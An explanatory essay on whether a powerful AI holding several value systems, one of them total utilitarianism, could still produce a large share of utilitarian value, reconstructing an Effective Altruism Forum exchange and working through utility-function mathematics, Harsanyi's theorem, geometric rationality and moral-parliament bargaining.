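# Could an AI with several value systems still produce a large share of utilitarian value?

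## The question and the exchange that posed it

Utilitarianism is the moral view that the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing. The form at issue here is total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the total happiness of everyone who ever lives minus their total suffering. Most people hold some other view of what makes outcomes good, such as a religious ethic or the ordinary mixture of family, freedom, beauty and a decent life for the people they know. A value system is any view of what makes outcomes good, including utilitarianism.

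Suppose an AI became powerful enough to decide how most of the matter and energy within civilisation's reach is used, and that it had several value systems among its final goals, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. Such an AI is pluralist if it spends a substantial share of its resources on each value system. It is partly utilitarian if one of them is utilitarianism, with more than token weight. A utilitarian might judge the resulting future about half as good as the best possible one, or almost worthless. People who have thought about this disagree about which judgement is right and about whether such an AI could come to exist.

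Both disagreements came up in the comments under a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good with limited time and money. The post was written by Joshc, whom commenters called Josh. He is Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher. METR's staff page *Josh Clymer* lists his work there as threat modelling (working out how AI systems could cause catastrophic harm) and his earlier job as project manager at the Center for AI Safety. The exchange most likely dates from 2022. Joshc's comment history, *All of Joshc's Comments + Replies*, seems to show the newest comments first, and these comments appear well below a remark about a competition that lost its funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November of that year.

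### Three futures and a factor of 10^15

People who worry about AI often talk about P(doom), the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. Joshc argued that a utilitarian should care more about P(utopia), and compared three futures to show why.

Joshc gave the worst of the three futures, human extinction, a utility of zero. In the "mediocre" future, a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, follows non-utilitarian values, probably normal human ones. People settle every reachable galaxy, and ten billion happy humans live around each star. In the utopia, the superintelligence pursues utility itself and uses all the energy it can get to create positive experiences. Joshc estimated that the utopia would have at least 10^15 times the utility of the mediocre future.

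A rough check gives the same order of magnitude. The Sun puts out about 4 × 10^26 watts. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so ten billion brains use 2 × 10^11 watts. The Sun's output could therefore power about 2 × 10^15 times as many brains. This estimate leaves out any gain from designing minds that produce more happiness per watt than human brains do.

With a ratio that large, almost all the expected value comes from the utopia. Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the mediocre future has a value of 1, then saving humanity from certain extinction, only to reach that future, is worth 1. Raising the probability of utopia by one in a trillion is worth 10^-12 × 10^15, or 1,000. Joshc therefore told a critic that the normal-human-values outcome "hardly contributes to EV calculations at all". On this basis he suggested, among other things, that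 investing in AI capabilities at Anthropic could be good because it might raise the chance that effective altruists end up in control of the most powerful AI, though he granted that it could also bring such AI sooner.

The arithmetic holds only if the probability of utopia is not extremely small. One commenter asked what would follow if it were below 10^-25. Utopia would then contribute less than a ten-billionth of the expected value of a mediocre future that was guaranteed. The commenter also pointed out that high stakes do not make an outcome easy to influence.

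Other readers went after the descriptions of the futures. A commenter called Larks thought the mediocre future oddly poor. Ten billion people per star is fewer than forecasters expect one unimproved planet to support, and a superintelligence serving human wishes would surely manage more. Toby Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*, has a similar complaint about estimates by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who assumed one billion lives per century around each star. Newberry notes that this is below almost every estimate of what the Earth alone can carry, and many orders of magnitude below what the Solar System could plausibly support. (Ten billion people who each live for a century come to only ten times Bostrom's figure.)

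Larks's objection matters a good deal for the figure of 10^15. If ordinary human values led people to use the whole output of each star, at a lavish 10,000 watts per person where the utopia needs 20 watts per mind, the utopia would hold 500 times as many minds, and the factor of 10^15 would disappear. The figure is a ratio between two futures as Joshc described them, and it should not be cited as a measurement of how far human values fall short of utilitarian ones.

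Guy Raveh, another commenter, objected to the utopia itself. He thought a universe converted into simulated brains, without galaxies, plants or hills, would be a nightmare, and he doubted that many people would want to live in it. Joshc replied that the simulated minds could interact with one another, and that leaving some matter for the necessary computers would reduce the number of brains by no more than about a factor of ten. This addresses the concern that the brains would be lonely, but hardly addresses Raveh's concern about the worth of things other than experience, which utilitarianism doesn't value for their own sake. Someone who shares Raveh's view can still ask how much utilitarian value a given future would contain, but will care less about the answer.

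### Utility functions, and goals that can be satisfied

The argument that followed in the comments turns on a few technical ideas.

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that an agent's choices can be described as maximizing the expected number. The numbers describe what the agent would choose, including between gambles, and need not appear anywhere inside it. Ryan Beck, who commented on the post, found it unnatural to give extinction a zero, since this seemed to hide how bad extinction is. Joshc answered that the zero point makes no difference. Adding the same constant to every number, or multiplying every number by the same positive factor, doesn't change the agent's decisions.

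Such changes preserve the ratios between differences, which gives "half as good" a meaning. If extinction counts as zero, one future is half as good as another when a utilitarian would be indifferent between having it for certain and tossing a coin for the better future or extinction.

The utilitarian value of an outcome is the total wellbeing it contains. It can be stated as a share of the most that the same resources could have produced. On this scale, Joshc's utopia scores 1 and his mediocre future scores at most 10^-15. The share is negative if an outcome contains more suffering than happiness. Several commenters complained that the post left such outcomes out. One reader replied that a total utilitarian has little to fear from 10^30 suffering people in a universe with 10^40 flourishing ones. Another reader, also a utilitarian, answered that he would find that universe extremely awful.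 They disagreed about how to weigh suffering against happiness. The share as defined here weighs them equally.

Total utilitarianism is linear in resources, so two galaxies of happy lives are twice as good as one, and each further galaxy adds just as much value. Many other value systems are satiable, which means that a small part of the available resources can satisfy them almost completely. Someone who wants comfort, a thriving community and some wilderness to walk in may have nearly everything they want on one planet. Forum writers tend to call linear value systems "scope-sensitive" and satiable ones "scope-insensitive".

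Let r be the fraction of all resources that goes to a value system. A linear value system has utility u(r) = r. A simple satiable one has u(r) = r / (r + k), where k is a tiny number. If k is one billionth, a ten-millionth of all resources gives 99% of the maximum possible utility. *Better Futures*, from the research group Forethought, draws a similar distinction between unbounded views, on which value can grow without limit, and bounded ones, on which it has a ceiling. A bounded view is not necessarily satiable, because getting near the ceiling might take most of the universe's resources.

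### The exchange, step by step

The post claimed that the probability of the AI having utilitarian values dominates the expected-value calculation. A commenter, Mau, proposed a friendly amendment that the probability of the AI having *partly* utilitarian values dominates instead. Mau used "dominates" to mean that this probability is the largest single factor, though others also matter.

Two premises supported the amendment. The first was that a partly utilitarian AI, if it gave utilitarianism enough weight, would be only a few times less valuable than a fully utilitarian one, because a compromise can mostly satisfy both satiable and utilitarian values. Mau guessed that it might be half as valuable. The second was that a partly utilitarian AI was more than a few times likelier, because developers would find that a mixture better reflected their own values and caused less political trouble.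 A promise of pluralism would also make losing the race to build advanced AI less terrible for the losers, so developers would cut fewer corners on safety. If the gain in probability outweighs the loss in value, the mixture has the higher expected value.

Zach Stein-Perlman disagreed. He wrote that an AI that was partly utilitarian in the usual sense would produce orders of magnitude less utility than one that optimised for utility, because pursuing anything else probably diverges from pursuing utility once the system is capable enough. He linked to a separate argument for this divergence. If "partly utilitarian" is instead defined to include only systems that produce a decent fraction of the maximum possible utility, he thought such a system "extremely unlikely to exist".

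Joshc then sided with Stein-Perlman and cited his factor of 10^15. If a reasonable candidate for a partly utilitarian AI leads to ten billion happy humans per star, an AI that spends every joule on positive experience does 10^15 times better. Mau asked why anyone would regard that candidate as partly utilitarian, since it sounded hardly utilitarian at all. Mau had in mind an agent that decides by something like a moral parliament, a procedure in which delegates for different moral views vote or bargain, with more than a tenth of the seats for utilitarianism.

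Some of the disagreement up to this point was about the meaning of "partly utilitarian." Joshc took it to describe an AI whose values overlap with utilitarian ones, as ordinary human values do because they include happiness. Mau meant an AI that sets aside part of the universe and uses it exactly as a utilitarian would.

Mau then gave Stein-Perlman the example of a powerful agent with a mixed objective, which devotes about half of the accessible universe to utilitarianism, about half to some other linear value system, and a few planets to common satiable human values. By utilitarian standards, this universe would be about half as good as one devoted to utility alone, however capable the agent became, because greater capability would improve the utilitarian half and the best possible future by the same proportion. The agent would therefore produce a large share of the possible utility while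 also optimising for something else. Mau offered to argue, if anyone doubted it, that some utility functions lead to roughly this outcome, but nobody took up the offer.

Joshc conceded at once, writing that he had not understood Mau at first and that the framework in his post was wrong. His three futures left out shares between 10^-15 and 1, where Mau's universe falls. He now thought the quantity to watch was the expected representation of utilitarianism in the AI's values. People could therefore work on both the probability that the AI ends up with unintended goals and how much representation utilitarianism gets if it does not. The forum marks his 10^15 comment as no longer endorsed by its author. He gave up using that figure against partly utilitarian AI, but nothing Mau wrote affects the ratio between the original two futures.

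Stein-Perlman's answer was more guarded. He agreed that the universe in the example would presumably be about half as good, but noted that utilitarian value might not be proportional to resources. With large economies of scale, such as value growing as the square of the resources used, half the universe would yield a quarter of the maximum. He suggested that the AI could then toss a coin and give everything to the winning side, which would bring the expected share back to a half.

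He allowed that a split might come about through trade or coordination, but it felt unlikely to him. He did not expect a superintelligence to have much moral uncertainty, or to devote large amounts of resources to several different aims because of the uncertainty it had. He also still thought that any resources that go to other aims produce about zero utility, which is compatible with everything in Mau's example.

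Mau asked whether the compromise was really so hard to produce, since people who had learned to give AI systems the goals they intend could align one to a suitably pluralistic person or group, or perhaps reward pluralism directly in training. Stein-Perlman summed up his reply as "no, but". He did not claim that a split was technically difficult, but he expected either that a single agent would hold nearly all influence and have no need to compromise, or that several agents would come to share final goals. He thought either outcome was more likely than a lasting compromise between influential agents with different preferences.

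Mau kept some reservations, chiefly that a team would build any advanced AI and that its members would press for a compromise among themselves. But Mau also added a note to the opening comment, now less sure that partly utilitarian AI is more than a few times as likely as fully utilitarian AI. Mau was also unsure which mattered more, though neither was likely to matter more than ten times as much as the other. Joshc, in conceding, had agreed that partly utilitarian AI has the higher expected value. That conclusion requires the premises about both likelihood and value, and Mau's example supports only the one about value.

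### Existence and likelihood

Stein-Perlman's phrase "extremely unlikely to exist" can mean two things. One is that no coherent set of goals would lead a capable agent to divide the universe and leave utilitarians a large share. That is a claim about mathematics and decision theory, and a single example of a suitable utility function refutes it. The other is that no real process, whether training, bargaining or a decision by a company's leaders, is likely to give a powerful AI such goals and keep them in place. Evidence about this second claim has to come from how AI systems acquire their goals and who has a say in choosing them.

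Answering one of these questions does little to settle the other. Infinitely many utility functions will never be built into anything, so the existence of one that splits the universe is weak evidence that an AI will have it. The idea can also be coherent even if it is unlikely, and people can sometimes choose to change how likely it is. By the end of the thread, Stein-Perlman had stopped disputing that such a function exists, although Mau had described the divided universe without writing down a utility function that produces it. Writing one down takes some care, because the most obvious way to combine two linear goals does not lead to a split. On likelihood, both offered only intuitions and a few considerations about teams and companies, and both admitted this.

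### Share times efficiency

A simple identity helps to keep the disagreements apart:

share of utilitarian value = share of resources × efficiency of their use − losses from conflict

If an AI uses different resources for different ends, one calculates the product for each portion and adds the results. Efficiency is the wellbeing a portion produces divided by the most it could have produced. Resources controlled by a perfect utilitarian have an efficiency of 1. Losses from conflict are the wellbeing lost because parties with different goals arm themselves, fight or carry out threats against each other.

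With no conflict, the futures from the thread and two variations on them come out as follows.

| Future | Resources × efficiency | Share of utilitarian value |
|---|---|---|
| Utopia | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre future | 1 × 10^-15 | 10^-15 |
| Mau's divided universe | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 | 0.5 |
| The same, if the other half is a tenth as good at producing wellbeing | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.55 |
| A tenth of the universe for wellbeing, the rest worthless | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 | 0.1 |

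Stein-Perlman's view that other goals produce about zero utility concerns the efficiency of the portion that utilitarians do not control. Even if the view is entirely right, the divided universe still produces half the possible utility, because the utilitarian portion accounts for that half by itself. The total would be near zero only if the utilitarian portion were tiny, whoever ran it used it badly, or conflict consumed most of what it produced. If the remaining resources turn out to have an efficiency well above zero, an AI might do respectably by utilitarian standards without having utilitarianism among its goals.

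The resource share in the identity is also different from utilitarianism's weight in a decision procedure, as Mau noticed after Joshc's concession. "Representation" might mean the percentage of utilitarian delegates in a moral parliament or how good the outcome is compared with the utilitarian optimum, and these can differ. If all the other delegates stood for satiable views, 5% of the seats might be enough to get utilitarians more than half of what they want, since the others would have little use for most of the universe. Stein-Perlman had already argued, however, that if two equally powerful agents merge, one with linear goals and one with satiable goals, the agent with satiable goals may still hold out for half of everything, whether or not it has much use for it.

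## Which utility functions divide resources between goals

Mau offered to show that some utility function would lead an agent to split the universe between goals. Such a function is trivial to construct. If every outcome in which utilitarianism gets half of all resources has utility 1 and every other outcome has utility 0, an agent that maximises expected utility will aim for a half split. But nobody would arrive at that function without starting from the answer. It is more informative to ask when an agent would spend resources on more than one goal if it maximised a weighted sum of how well each goal does.

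### Linear goals

Let the agent's total resources equal 1, and let x_i be the share it spends on goal i. Each unit of resources produces a_i units of whatever the goal is about, such as wellbeing, so a_i is the goal's productivity. If every goal is linear in resources and goal i has weight w_i, the agent maximises

U = w_1 a_1 x_1 + w_2 a_2 x_2 + …

Moving resources from goal 2 to goal 1 raises U if w_1 a_1 is larger than w_2 a_2. The gain per unit is constant, so the agent gives everything to the goal with the highest weight times productivity, which economists call a corner solution. With equal productivity, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 lead to a 100/0 division, and so do weights of 0.501 and 0.499. At an exact tie the agent is indifferent between all divisions, but the slightest change in a weight or a productivity breaks the tie.

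An AI could put a weight of 0.499 on utilitarianism and still spend nothing on it, which is a problem for the idea of a partly utilitarian AI.

The argument assumes that all resources are alike. If they differ, the agent compares weight times productivity separately for each kind. Suppose two goals have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, but the goal with the lower weight is twice as productive as the other on half of the resources. It scores 0.8 against 0.6 there, so it gets that half. A goal tied to Earth and its history might get the matter near the Sun in this way. But nearly all the resources are in distant galaxies, and it is hard to see why one distant galaxy would suit a goal much better than another.

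### Diminishing returns

Now suppose that each further unit spent on a goal counts for less than the one before. A standard way to write this is

U = w_1 x_1^(1−h)/(1−h) + w_2 x_2^(1−h)/(1−h) + …

The number h measures how fast returns diminish. At h = 0 the goals are linear again. At h = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the natural logarithm, ln x_i, replaces each fraction.

A little more for goal i is worth w_i x_i^(−h) per unit, so doubling a goal's share divides the worth of its next unit by 2^h. At the optimum, the last unit must be worth the same in every use, since otherwise the agent could gain by moving it. For two goals this means

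w_1 x_1^(−h) = w_2 x_2^(−h), and therefore x_1/x_2 = (w_1/w_2)^(1/h).

The same holds for every pair of goals, so each share is proportional to w_i^(1/h). With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and h = 1, the shares equal the weights. At h = 0.5, the agent divides resources in proportion to the squares of the weights, 0.36 to 0.16, or about 69/31. At h = 0.1, it divides them in proportion to the tenth powers, and because (0.6/0.4)^10 is about 58, the split is about 98/2.

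So even weak curvature splits resources between goals, but the shares resemble the weights only when curvature is strong. At h = 0.1, doubling a goal's share lowers the worth of the next unit by only 7%, and the goal with 40% of the weight gets 2% of the resources. It always gets something, because for any h above zero, the worth of another unit grows without limit as a goal's share approaches zero.

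Productivity enters if the diminishing returns apply to what a goal produces, a_i x_i, and not to the resources it uses. The shares are then proportional to

w_i^(1/h) × a_i^((1−h)/h)

At h = 1 the second exponent is zero, so productivity doesn't affect how the agent divides its resources. The logarithm of a_i x_i is ln a_i + ln x_i, and the agent can't change ln a_i. The more productive goal gets more than its weight alone would give it when h is below 1, and less when h is above 1, because it then needs fewer resources to reach the point where further gains add little utility.

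| h | Weights 0.6 and 0.4, equal productivity | Equal weights, one goal ten times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55/45 | 24/76 |
| 1 | 60/40 | 50/50 |
| 0.5 | 69/31 | 91/9 |
| 0.1 | 98/2 | all but a billionth to the productive goal |
| 0 | 100/0 | 100/0 |

With these pieces, a function for Mau's universe fits on one line. Let x go to utilitarianism, z to another linear value system and y to ordinary human values:

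U = √x + √z + (1 − e^(−y/k)), with k = 10^−23

The agent gives almost exactly half of all resources to each of the two linear value systems and about 5 × 10^−22 to ordinary human values. The reachable universe contains 20 billion galaxies (Moorhouse and MacAskill, *No Easy Eutopia*, Forethought, 2025). With a hundred billion stars in each galaxy, ordinary human values get about one star's worth of resources.

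The square root is part of the agent's utility function, but under utilitarianism, two happy galaxies are still twice as good as one. Whatever maximizes total wellbeing also maximizes its square root, so if the results of its actions are certain, the agent uses the utilitarian half of the resources just as a utilitarian would.

### Satiable goals and the remainder

A different route to a split needs no curvature in the utilitarian term at all. Take a linear utilitarian term with a weight of 0.05 and a satiable term with a weight of 0.95:

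U = 0.05x + 0.95(1 − e^(−y/0.01)), with x + y = 1

An extra unit of resources for utilitarianism is always worth 0.05. An extra unit for the satiable goal is worth 95 at first, but this falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, each time its share y grows by 0.01. The two values are equal when e^(100y) = 1,900, so y = ln(1,900)/100. The satiable goal therefore gets about 7.5% of the resources, which satisfies it to 99.9%, and utilitarianism gets the other 92.5% even though it has only a twentieth of the weight.

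The exact weight hardly matters here. Even with a weight of 0.0001, utilitarianism would get about 86% of the resources and the satiable goal about 14%. How the satiable goal approaches its ceiling matters more. The function y/(y + 0.01) has the same ceiling as the exponential but approaches it more slowly. With this function, and the original weight of 0.05 for utilitarianism, the satiable goal takes 43%. The slower approach makes little difference if the satiable goal's needs are tiny. With a billionth in place of the 0.01, it takes about 0.014%.

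Adding a second linear goal with a weight of 0.06 reduces the utilitarian share from 92.5% to zero. The satiable goal gets about 7.4%, and the new goal gets the remaining 92.6%. Utilitarianism's weight is unchanged, but all the resources left over from the satiable goal go to whichever linear goal has the larger weight.

The least satiable goals therefore compete for the remainder, so a utilitarian who wants to know how a mixture will turn out should look at those goals first. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* similarly argues that if people deliberately choose how to use the cosmos, most resources will go to the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly, and these need not be altruistic. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives an example in which each person values basic comforts with steeply diminishing returns and simulations of themselves linearly. Each person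 also values a good that everybody appreciates linearly, but at one five-billionth of the rate for simulations. A dictator with these preferences would buy enough comforts, then spend everything else on simulated selves and nothing on the shared good.

Mau's optimism depended on there being few competitors of this kind. In a comment on Joshc's post *p utopia is more important than p doom*, which started the exchange, Mau wrote that nearly all popular value systems are at least somewhat scope-insensitive, and asked whether there was a prominent exception besides utilitarianism. Nobody in the thread named one. Forethought has candidates, though they are preferences more than value systems. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want ever more copies of themselves, more galaxies to own as collector's items, or more shrines to their own image. Few people today have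 reason to think about whether they want these things without limit, so it is hard to tell how common such preferences would be among people who could act on them. In the example, a single such preference with slightly more weight than utilitarianism is enough to displace it.

Some value systems that look satiable are not. The function above assumes that the satiable goal depends only on its own share y. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that, from certain environmentalist perspectives, the only good outcome may be to leave most of the reachable cosmos as a permanent nature preserve. People with such a view would object to what happens in the utilitarian portion, however large their own share. If the function includes a penalty of 0.06x, each unit the agent spends on wellbeing lowers U by 0.01 on balance, so the agent leaves the remainder idle.

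Another difficulty is that a weight of 0.05 has no meaning until somebody fixes the scale, because multiplying a goal's utility function by ten and dividing its weight by ten changes nothing. The examples here use a scale on which a goal scores 1 if it is satisfied as fully as the whole universe allows. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against using such a scale to compare moral views. In the 1920s, cosmologists began to appreciate that the reachable universe is more than a billion times larger than people had thought. On this scale, anyone who learned this would have had to give an unbounded view less than a billionth of its former weight in decisions about things of known size, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find absurd. They prefer methods that give unbounded views more influence, for instance by equalising how much the value of outcomes varies on each view. The choice of scale makes little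 difference to the final split between a linear and a satiable goal, because the linear goal gets most of the remainder at almost any weight, but it can determine which of two linear goals gets everything.

### What rationality requires

Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, an agent can rationally split its resources between goals even if it cares more about one of them.

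*Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) sets out the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms on which the theory rests. They concern prospects, meaning outcomes with probabilities attached. Completeness means the agent can compare any two prospects, and transitivity means the comparisons form a consistent order. Under independence, if one prospect is better than another, adding the same chance of a third prospect to both does not reverse the ranking. Continuity rules out infinite stakes. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B when the chance of A is high enough, and worse than B when it is low enough.

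An agent that gives each outcome a finite number and ranks prospects by the expected number satisfies all four. Any two numbers stand in an order, which takes care of completeness and transitivity. The same chance of a third prospect adds the same amount to both expected values, so independence holds, and continuity holds because no number is infinite. The axioms leave the numbers themselves open. A half split of the universe is an outcome in its own right, different from a 50% chance of getting all of it, and the agent may give it any number it likes. So the functions with square roots and exponentials are perfectly coherent. (The pure logarithm needs a small repair, since ln 0 is minus infinity. Adding a tiny constant to each share, or choosing h just below 1, is enough.)

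A stronger argument for corner solutions comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi studied how to combine the interests of several people, and he added one condition to the axioms, called ex-ante Pareto. Under this condition, if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. He proved that the overall ranking must then follow a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. *A fungibility theorem*, an article on the forum LessWrong, applies a similar result to the several values of one agent and concludes that the agent should maximise a weighted sum of them.

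The core of the proof, adapted from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's presentation with two goals in place of two people, compares two ways to use a coin toss. In the first, heads gives each goal a galaxy and tails gives neither anything. In the second, heads gives a galaxy to one goal and tails gives a galaxy to the other. Each goal has a 50% chance of a galaxy either way, so by ex-ante Pareto the agent must be indifferent. If the agent maximises expected utility and assigns zero to the outcome where neither goal gets anything, indifference means that the value of both goals having a galaxy equals the value of only the first having one plus the value of only the second having one. The utilities therefore add, with no bonus for a balanced split.

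A weighted sum of utilities can divide resources between goals. The mixture of 0.05 and 0.95 above is a weighted sum of the kind Harsanyi described, and it divides the universe because one of its terms is satiable. A weighted sum gives everything to one goal only if every goal's utility is linear in the same interchangeable resources.

For two linear goals, though, the theorem does matter. Suppose economies of scale make a universe devoted to one goal 10% more productive, so that the winner of a coin toss for the whole universe would get the equivalent of 1.1 universes. Measured linearly, the toss is better for both goals, giving each an expected 0.55 instead of the 0.5 from an even split. An agent that maximises √x + √z gives the even split a score of 1.41 and the toss 1.05, so it chooses the split. It satisfies all four axioms but rejects an option that is better for both of its goals.

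A small violation of the Pareto condition is not enough to make a rule divide resources between goals. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proved that if a rule violates the Pareto conditions by no more than some margin, its values stay within half that margin of a weighted sum. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the weighted sum is 0.6 when the first goal gets all the resources and 0.5 when the two goals share them equally. Such a rule can therefore prefer the equal split only if the margin is at least 0.1, which is a tenth of the difference between fully satisfying both goals and giving them nothing.

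The utilitarian in the original exchange multiplies value by probability and takes the best gamble, which makes utility linear in value. Other goals may not be linear in this sense. A goal's utility in Harsanyi's theorem reflects its attitude to gambles, and the economist Amartya Sen objected that this need not match amounts of wellbeing, a point Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept. For example, if utility is the square root of wellbeing, giving two people five units each is better than giving one person ten and the other none, and each person would prefer a moderate amount for certain to a double-or-nothing gamble. A value system that is risk-averse in this way about the whole future would be content with √x, and the conflict with Pareto would disappear.

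### Coin tosses and geometric rationality

For this risk-neutral utilitarian, getting half of the universe for certain is worth 0.5, and so is a fair coin toss for all of it (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0). The toss is better if value rises as the square of resources, which is the case for which Stein-Perlman suggested it. If value rises as the square root of resources, half of the universe is worth 0.71, so the split is better. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it very implausible that value rises faster than resources. They also find bounded views more plausible than views on which value rises more slowly than resources but has no ceiling. The linear case, in which the toss and the split are equal, therefore matters most for a utilitarian.

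The equality makes corner solutions less alarming before anyone knows the weights. Suppose the people building an AI think there is an even chance that utilitarianism will have a weight of 0.05 and a rival 0.06, or the reverse. The AI will give utilitarianism either 92.6% of the universe or nothing, so the expected share is about 46%. A utilitarian who counts only expected value has no reason to prefer a compromise that reliably gives utilitarianism 46%, but people who would be horrified to lose everything over such a small difference in weights do have a reason to prefer it.

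Scott Garrabrant, a researcher who works on the theory of rational agents, has proposed a different way to combine goals, in which the agent would care about the split for its own sake. He calls it geometric rationality. An ordinary average adds, whereas a geometric average multiplies. In *The geometric expectation* he describes techniques that maximise a geometric average, or equivalently an expected logarithm, and connects them with Nash bargaining, a rule for dividing the gains from an agreement. For two goals the agent maximises

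(expected utility of goal 1)^(w_1) × (expected utility of goal 2)^(w_2)

If both goals are linear, this is x_1^(w_1) × x_2^(w_2). Its logarithm is w_1 ln x_1 + w_2 ln x_2, which is the earlier h = 1 case, so each goal gets a share of the resources equal to its weight. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 lead to a 60/40 split even though neither goal has diminishing returns.

Garrabrant's agent matches the h = 1 case only when chance isn't involved. An expected-utility agent with logarithmic utility takes the logarithm of each outcome and then averages, while Garrabrant's agent averages for each goal first and then multiplies. Suppose the agent has two equally weighted goals and one indivisible planet to allocate. If either goal gets the planet, the result is √(1 × 0) = 0. If the agent tosses a coin, each goal gets half a planet in expectation, and the result is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. The agent therefore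 strictly prefers the toss to either of its possible outcomes. *Unpacking geometric rationality* (2025) attributes this preference to multiplying one party's expected utility by the other's.

Garrabrant acknowledges in *Local memes against geometric rationality* that an agent with a utility function can never strictly prefer a lottery to every outcome in it. He gives up the independence axiom, which implies that if it is equally good for either goal to have the planet, every lottery between those two results is equally good too. He keeps ex-ante Pareto, because the product of the goals' expected utilities rises whenever one of them rises and the other does not fall, as long as both are above zero. The agent with square roots keeps independence and gives up ex-ante Pareto. By Harsanyi's theorem, no agent can keep both conditions, along with the other axioms, and still strictly prefer a compromise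 between linear goals.

Giving up independence creates a practical problem. Once the coin has landed and one goal has the planet, the product is zero again, so an agent that reconsidered after each toss would keep wanting another, and might even pay for it. The agent can avoid this by sticking to the policy it chose before the first toss, but then it will sometimes act against what it would prefer if it started afresh.

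### Whether curvature can last to cosmic scale

Every split between linear value systems in this section, except the one over unlike resources, depends on diminishing returns or geometric averaging. Diminishing returns are much more plausible for a second car than for a ten-billionth galaxy of happy lives. On a linear view, that galaxy is worth no less than the one before it, because each part of the universe adds its value independently of the rest.

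Moorhouse and MacAskill give a further reason for doubt. The universe is probably far larger than the part that people can reach, and may contain a vast number of other civilisations. If an agent cares about the total amount of some good in the whole universe, it can change that total by only a tiny fraction. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over such a small interval, so the agent's returns are nearly constant across the choices it faces, even if they diminish over larger amounts.

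An agent with logarithmic returns can give everything to one goal even when the rest of the universe contains only twice as much of each good as the agent could produce. Suppose its weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the most it could add of either good is 1, and the rest of the universe already contains an amount B of each. It maximises 0.6 ln(B + x) + 0.4 ln(B + 1 − x), where x is the share of its resources it gives to the first goal. With B = 0 it splits its resources 60/40, and with B = 1 it splits them 80/20. When B is 2 or higher, it gives everything to the goal with the higher weight.

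An agent can avoid this by caring about the value it adds itself, or about how it divides the resources it controls. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such views difference-making, and object that they violate stochastic dominance, which requires an agent to prefer one prospect to another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Suppose the rest of the universe is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. One option adds 5 in both cases, for totals of 5 and 15. The other adds 16 if the rest is worth 0 and subtracts 4.5 if it is worth 10, for totals of 16 and 5.5. The second option is better by stochastic dominance, since 5.5 is more than 5 and 16 is more than 15. But an agent that counts only its own contribution, and ignores any part of it above 5, prefers the first.

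That is a serious objection to difference-making as an account of what is good, which is what Moorhouse and MacAskill were discussing, but a much weaker one to the claim that an AI could have such a function. An AI's designers might instruct it to divide what it controls in fixed proportions even if they don't believe value works that way. They might also want its utility function to have diminishing returns, so that a powerful AI doesn't take extreme gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a linear view ranks a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed future in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives in the Solar System.

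The share formula also doesn't need a constant tuned to the size of the universe, because the shares don't depend on the total amount of resources. An agent with h = 1 and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would split either a planet or 20 billion galaxies 60/40.

This works only if the curve has exactly this form at every scale. Suppose an agent maximises 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln z, with x and z in stars, but also has a linear term for the first goal worth one billionth per star. With a hundred stars to divide, the linear term has almost no effect and the agent splits them 60/40. With a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, the second goal gets about 400 million, or 0.4%, and adding more galaxies barely increases that number. Nobody who watched the agent divide a few stars could have detected the term that determines where almost all the resources go. If the linear term is the utilitarian one, utilitarians get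 nearly the whole universe. Forethought expects that once very rich people in the future have satisfied their other preferences, their spending will similarly depend mostly on whatever linear preferences they have.

Evidence from human behaviour points the other way, though it covers only a limited range of wealth. Forethought notes that people's spending today can be modelled with preferences that allocate a fixed fraction to each kind of good, whatever its price. This is the h = 1 case, in which productivity does not affect the split. If altruistic preferences were linear and selfish ones satiable, the very rich should give away most of what they have. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which at a 5% return yields $800 billion a year, and that they give about $50 billion of it, or 6%, to philanthropy. They may simply have found selfish uses for money whose returns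 diminish slowly. A billionaire's fortune is also only perhaps a hundred thousand times an ordinary one, whereas going from one star to the reachable universe multiplies resources by about 10^21. An AI that learned its preferences from human choices would have data on only the lowest part of that range, and how its utility function continued above it would depend on its training.

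## How bargaining between value systems divides resources

The designers of an AI could tell it to act on whatever agreement the supporters of different value systems would reach, rather than choosing the shape of its utility function. Or the supporters could actually bargain before anyone builds the AI. In either case, the division of resources depends on the rules of the bargain, especially the fallback point, which is what each party gets if they don't reach an agreement.

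Most of the detailed work on such rules comes from philosophers who study moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when you don't know which moral theory is correct. They weight each theory by your credence in it, which is how probable you think it is that the theory is correct. An AI with several final goals need not be morally uncertain, but the same rules work if the weights of its goals replace the credences.

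### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggested imagining that each moral theory sends delegates to a parliament, in numbers proportional to its probability. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote, and you do what the parliament decides.

The delegates believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so that a tenth of the votes gives it a 10% chance. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins. The false belief gives even a large bloc a reason to make concessions to a small one, whereas a bloc with 51% of the delegates could otherwise ignore everyone else. Because the winner isn't actually chosen at random, the agent never has to act on the result of a lottery.

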